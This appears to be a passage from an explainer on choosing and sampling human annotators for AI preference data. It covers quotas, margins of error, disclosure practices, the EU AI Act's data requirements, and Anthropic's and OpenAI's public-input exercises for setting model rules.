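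Developers should justify their quota variables with a pilot on items from the actual task. GRASP, which compares groups, is one suitable tool for this. The pilot should also check that people understand the question. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe how survey researchers spend weeks or months interviewing people to test whether most of the population reads a question the same way. If two groups read "harmful" differently, a sample that meets its quotas will still reproduce that misunderstanding.

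A company that employs its annotators may not be free to set demographic quotas. OpenAI said it could not legally hire by demographic group for InstructGPT, whereas PRISM and DIVE recruited research participants and did use quotas. Such an employer can still advertise in more places, ask about relevant experience and weight annotators' judgments afterwards. It can also keep its regular workforce for most of the data and pay a survey company to have a quota sample judge a small part of it.

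Screening should remove people who aren't doing the task, whatever their opinions. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest attention checks, such as "Choose yellow below", and recording how long people spend on each screen. In surveys, a message asking people who click too quickly to slow down did slow them, without making them quit. When it works, such a message is better than exclusion because the person stays in the pool. More detailed tracking, such as recording mouse movements, raises privacy concerns.

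The 2026 course also lists two practices that conflict with this standard: making annotators pass a test with known answers before they start, and monitoring their agreement in real time. Both are sensible for drawing boxes around cars or checking doses, but Coyne advises against using either to validate annotators on questions of value, because a representative pool should disagree wherever the population does.

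A developer should also report how many people in each group declined the task and how many started it but dropped out. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators find a set of violent images distressing, and half of those 40 quit. The measured share who find the images distressing falls from 40% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80), and the published labels don't show that anyone left. Comparing the early answers of people who quit with those of people who stayed would give some warning of this bias.

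### How many annotators does an item need?

If a share p of a group would choose option 1, the 95% margin of error for a random sample of n members is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when the group splits evenly. Setting p to 0.5 and the margin to 10 percentage points gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10², or about 96 annotators per item. Sampling 20 separate groups would take about 1,920 annotators per item. Comparing groups takes even more, because both estimates are uncertain. With 96 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 points, and narrowing it to 10 would take 192 people in each.

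The total falls if each person counts toward several groups. A pool of 480 people could have 96 from each of five ethnic groups and also be made up of 240 men and 240 women, with 160 people in each of three age groups. That covers ten groups with half the 960 people needed for ten separate samples of 96. Covering all 30 combinations of those traits, such as young Latinas, at the same sample size would take 2,880 people.

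Numbers like these are impossible for a whole dataset. The table shows what a developer could do with 100,000 judgments.

| Annotators per item | Items covered | What the developer can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Average answers for the pool and for large groups |
| 2 | 50,000 | Also the average agreement across the dataset |
| 10 | 10,000 | Also which items are close to unanimous |
| 96 | About 1,040 | How the pool splits on each item, to within 10 points |
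| 1,920 | 52 | How each of 20 groups splits on each item, to within 10 points |

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that about three annotators typically label each item, whereas a survey usually has far fewer questions and the whole sample answers each one. They conclude that no single item in such a dataset can have representative labels. Using one annotator per prompt can still be a good choice for training, because the money for repeated judgments can go to new prompts instead, but the developer then can't draw any conclusions about consensus.

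A reasonable compromise is to annotate most prompts once and a small subset many times. Of the 100,000 judgments, 80,000 could each go to a different prompt, and the other 20,000 could provide 96 judgments on each of about 208 prompts. Community Alignment has a similar structure. The developer should draw the subset at random, because choosing only contested prompts would make the whole dataset look more divided than it is. An additional set of contested prompts is also useful, as long as its results are kept separate.

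The best design for the subset depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate average pairwise agreement, it is better to spread the 20,000 judgments over 10,000 prompts, with two on each. If different people judge each prompt, the margin of error is at most about 1 point, compared with up to 3.4 points for the 208 heavily annotated prompts. But only those 208 prompts can show where the disagreement is, because the same average could come from mild disagreement everywhere or from an even split on a few subjects.

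Collecting many judgments per prompt is affordable for a subset of this size. If a judgment takes a minute and annotators earn $15 an hour, each judgment costs 25 cents before fees. Having 1,920 people judge each of 100,000 prompts would cost $48 million, but the subset's 20,000 judgments would cost $5,000. Xu and colleagues concede that preserving disagreement costs more and argue that developers should plan for the expense from the start.

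Alignment datasets should report agreement within and between groups with margins of error that account for repeated judgments by the same person. Suppose 1,000 people make 20 judgments each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, so the 20,000 judgments are about as informative about the population's average as 10,300 judgments from different people. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, makes this kind of adjustment in its main comparison. These margins also assume random recruitment, and the vaccination surveys showed that a large sample of volunteers can produce a wrong estimate with a small margin of error.

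### What should developers publish?

The polling industry has a model for disclosure. In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched its Transparency Initiative, whose members agree to publish their question wording, recruitment methods and weighting. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that members' polls have been more accurate than other companies'. Disclosure may not be the cause, since careful pollsters are probably more willing to join, but willingness to disclose is still useful information for anyone choosing between datasets.

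One recommendation is that AI developers release their instructions, examples, test questions and information about the annotators. Existing documentation schemes cover much of this. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe both the people who produced a text and those who annotated it. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 scheme for crowdsourced data, adds questions about how a project chose its annotators and its platform. Neither scheme can make a pool representative, but a developer that never decided whom its pool should represent will have to notice this when filling one in.

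The largest companies have moved the other way. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Some public datasets have improved. For example, NVIDIA now provides the individual annotations for HelpSteer2.

Per-annotator labels are the most useful data to publish, because other researchers can use them to recompute agreement, try different weights or look for groups that the developer didn't consider. They also carry the greatest privacy risk. If a developer recorded which of the 50 US states each annotator lived in, for a pool with the same size and 30 demographic combinations as DIVE's, there would be 1,500 combinations, and many annotators would be the only person in theirs. An employer or relative might recognize them and read their answers about religion or abortion.

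Developers therefore need to do more than remove names. They can publish broad categories, merge any combination with fewer than, say, ten people, and give each annotator a random ID that isn't reused in other datasets. Researchers who need finer detail could apply for access under an agreement. The judgments themselves can still be revealing, since a person's ratings of 20 responses about abortion more or less show their political opinion. Before annotators start, they should know exactly what the developer will release.

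### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act requires representative data only for high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or law enforcement, and it contains little about annotators. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as of July 2026, the data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. A general chatbot isn't covered merely because people ask it moral questions.

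The rule isn't in force yet either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment this year postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including their safety components.

Article 10 requires the data to suit the people on whom the system will be used. A hiring tool's data could look representative because they included applicants from every ethnic group, even if the same three recruiters had labeled every application. According to Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, data sets "including the labels" should be sufficiently representative. But recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves, so it is unclear whether three recruiters would be too few.

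Two other parts of Article 10 may matter more in practice. Developers must manage processes such as annotation, labeling and aggregation, and they must state their assumptions about what the data measure. The maker of the hiring tool would have to explain why three recruiters' opinions count as a measure of a good applicant. But developers who treat disagreement as error might delete dissenting labels to meet the requirement for error-free data.

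Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice asks them to describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data" in an answer of about 300 words on how they obtained their data. Regulators can request this description, but the form doesn't direct companies to give it to the public or to businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Annex 12* page says those businesses must receive information on the data's type and origin and how the company curated it, which need not include who the annotators were.

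Under the 2026 amendment, Article 4a also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access, delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and not pass them to anyone else. A developer relying on this provision could check whether its annotator pool is skewed by religion but could not publish each annotator's religion alongside their labels. Explicit consent, a separate route under EU data protection law, would suit a public dataset better.

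### Asking the public directly

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked the public to help set their models' rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which Americans proposed and voted on principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which people ranked responses to contested prompts. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

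| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Where they lived | United States | 19 countries, with about a third in the United States |
| What they judged | General principles, some of which they wrote | Four responses to each of 5–20 prompts |
| Who chose the questions | Largely the participants | OpenAI |
| Who wrote the final rules | Researchers, from the principles that won the vote | OpenAI, after an internal review |

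The samples are about the same size, but OpenAI's is spread much more thinly. CoVal, from the same study, has 986 prompts with an average of 16.7 participants each, so the margin of error on any one prompt is about 24 points. If a third of the participants on a typical prompt were American, about 11 people represented the other 18 countries. Participants also had to be able to read English. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where French is the official language, so most of the people the answer describes could not have taken part.

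Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda, but they voted on principles, which usually attract more agreement than specific cases do. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers selected guidelines by participants' votes, then manually grouped and rewrote them before training a model. Huang and colleagues report that four of them did this editing. Somebody has to remove duplicates and contradictions, but a small change of wording can alter what a principle permits.

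OpenAI's participants judged concrete responses, so less depended on how they interpreted a general rule. For comparison, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI presents as broad agreement with the Spec. But the model had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings might have agreed with people's nearly as often without the Spec. Having the model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the 80% to credit to the document. Agreement was also lower than average on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

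Combining participants' answers removed more disagreement. CoVal's full version keeps all the usable criteria that participants wrote or rated for a good response, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. For a prompt about Senegal, the shorter version drops a request for relevant Islamic context that the full version includes.

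Even so, the two versions predicted a crowd's rankings of new responses almost equally well, putting 75% and 76% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. A test against an average can't detect the loss of minority views, because averaging has already removed most of them. Developers who shorten a set of public preferences should also test how well the shortened set predicts each group's rankings.

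### Does a representative answer settle the matter?

Even a perfect sample can't show that a value is right, since majorities have approved of terrible things. This objection matters less if the public's role is to settle a dispute, as voters do when they choose a government without proving that it is the best one. Coyne's idea of authority gives the public this role. The group must be random or representative, and the developer must agree in advance to treat its decisions as more than advice.

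Neither exercise fully meets those conditions. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its survey suggested, postponed some and rejected others, and it says it is less likely to change its highest-level rules. It has a reasonable argument for keeping control, since participants judged one conversation at a time and could not see, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run mass political manipulation. But this means the public only advised OpenAI, which made the decisions and remains responsible for the result. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping most of the power.

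*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's process amounts to majority rule. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule because they expect to win some votes and lose others. That reason does not apply to a group that loses nearly every time. A preference dataset can produce such a group if the same people are outnumbered on one item after another. With per-annotator labels, a developer can count how often each group loses. If one group loses far more often than the others, a larger representative sample will show the same pattern, and the developer has to decide whether that group needs protection from the majority.

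A chatbot often needs one default answer even when people disagree. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues a single binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions so that later judges can reconsider them. A dataset could likewise keep the minority's labels and reasons next to the majority's choice.
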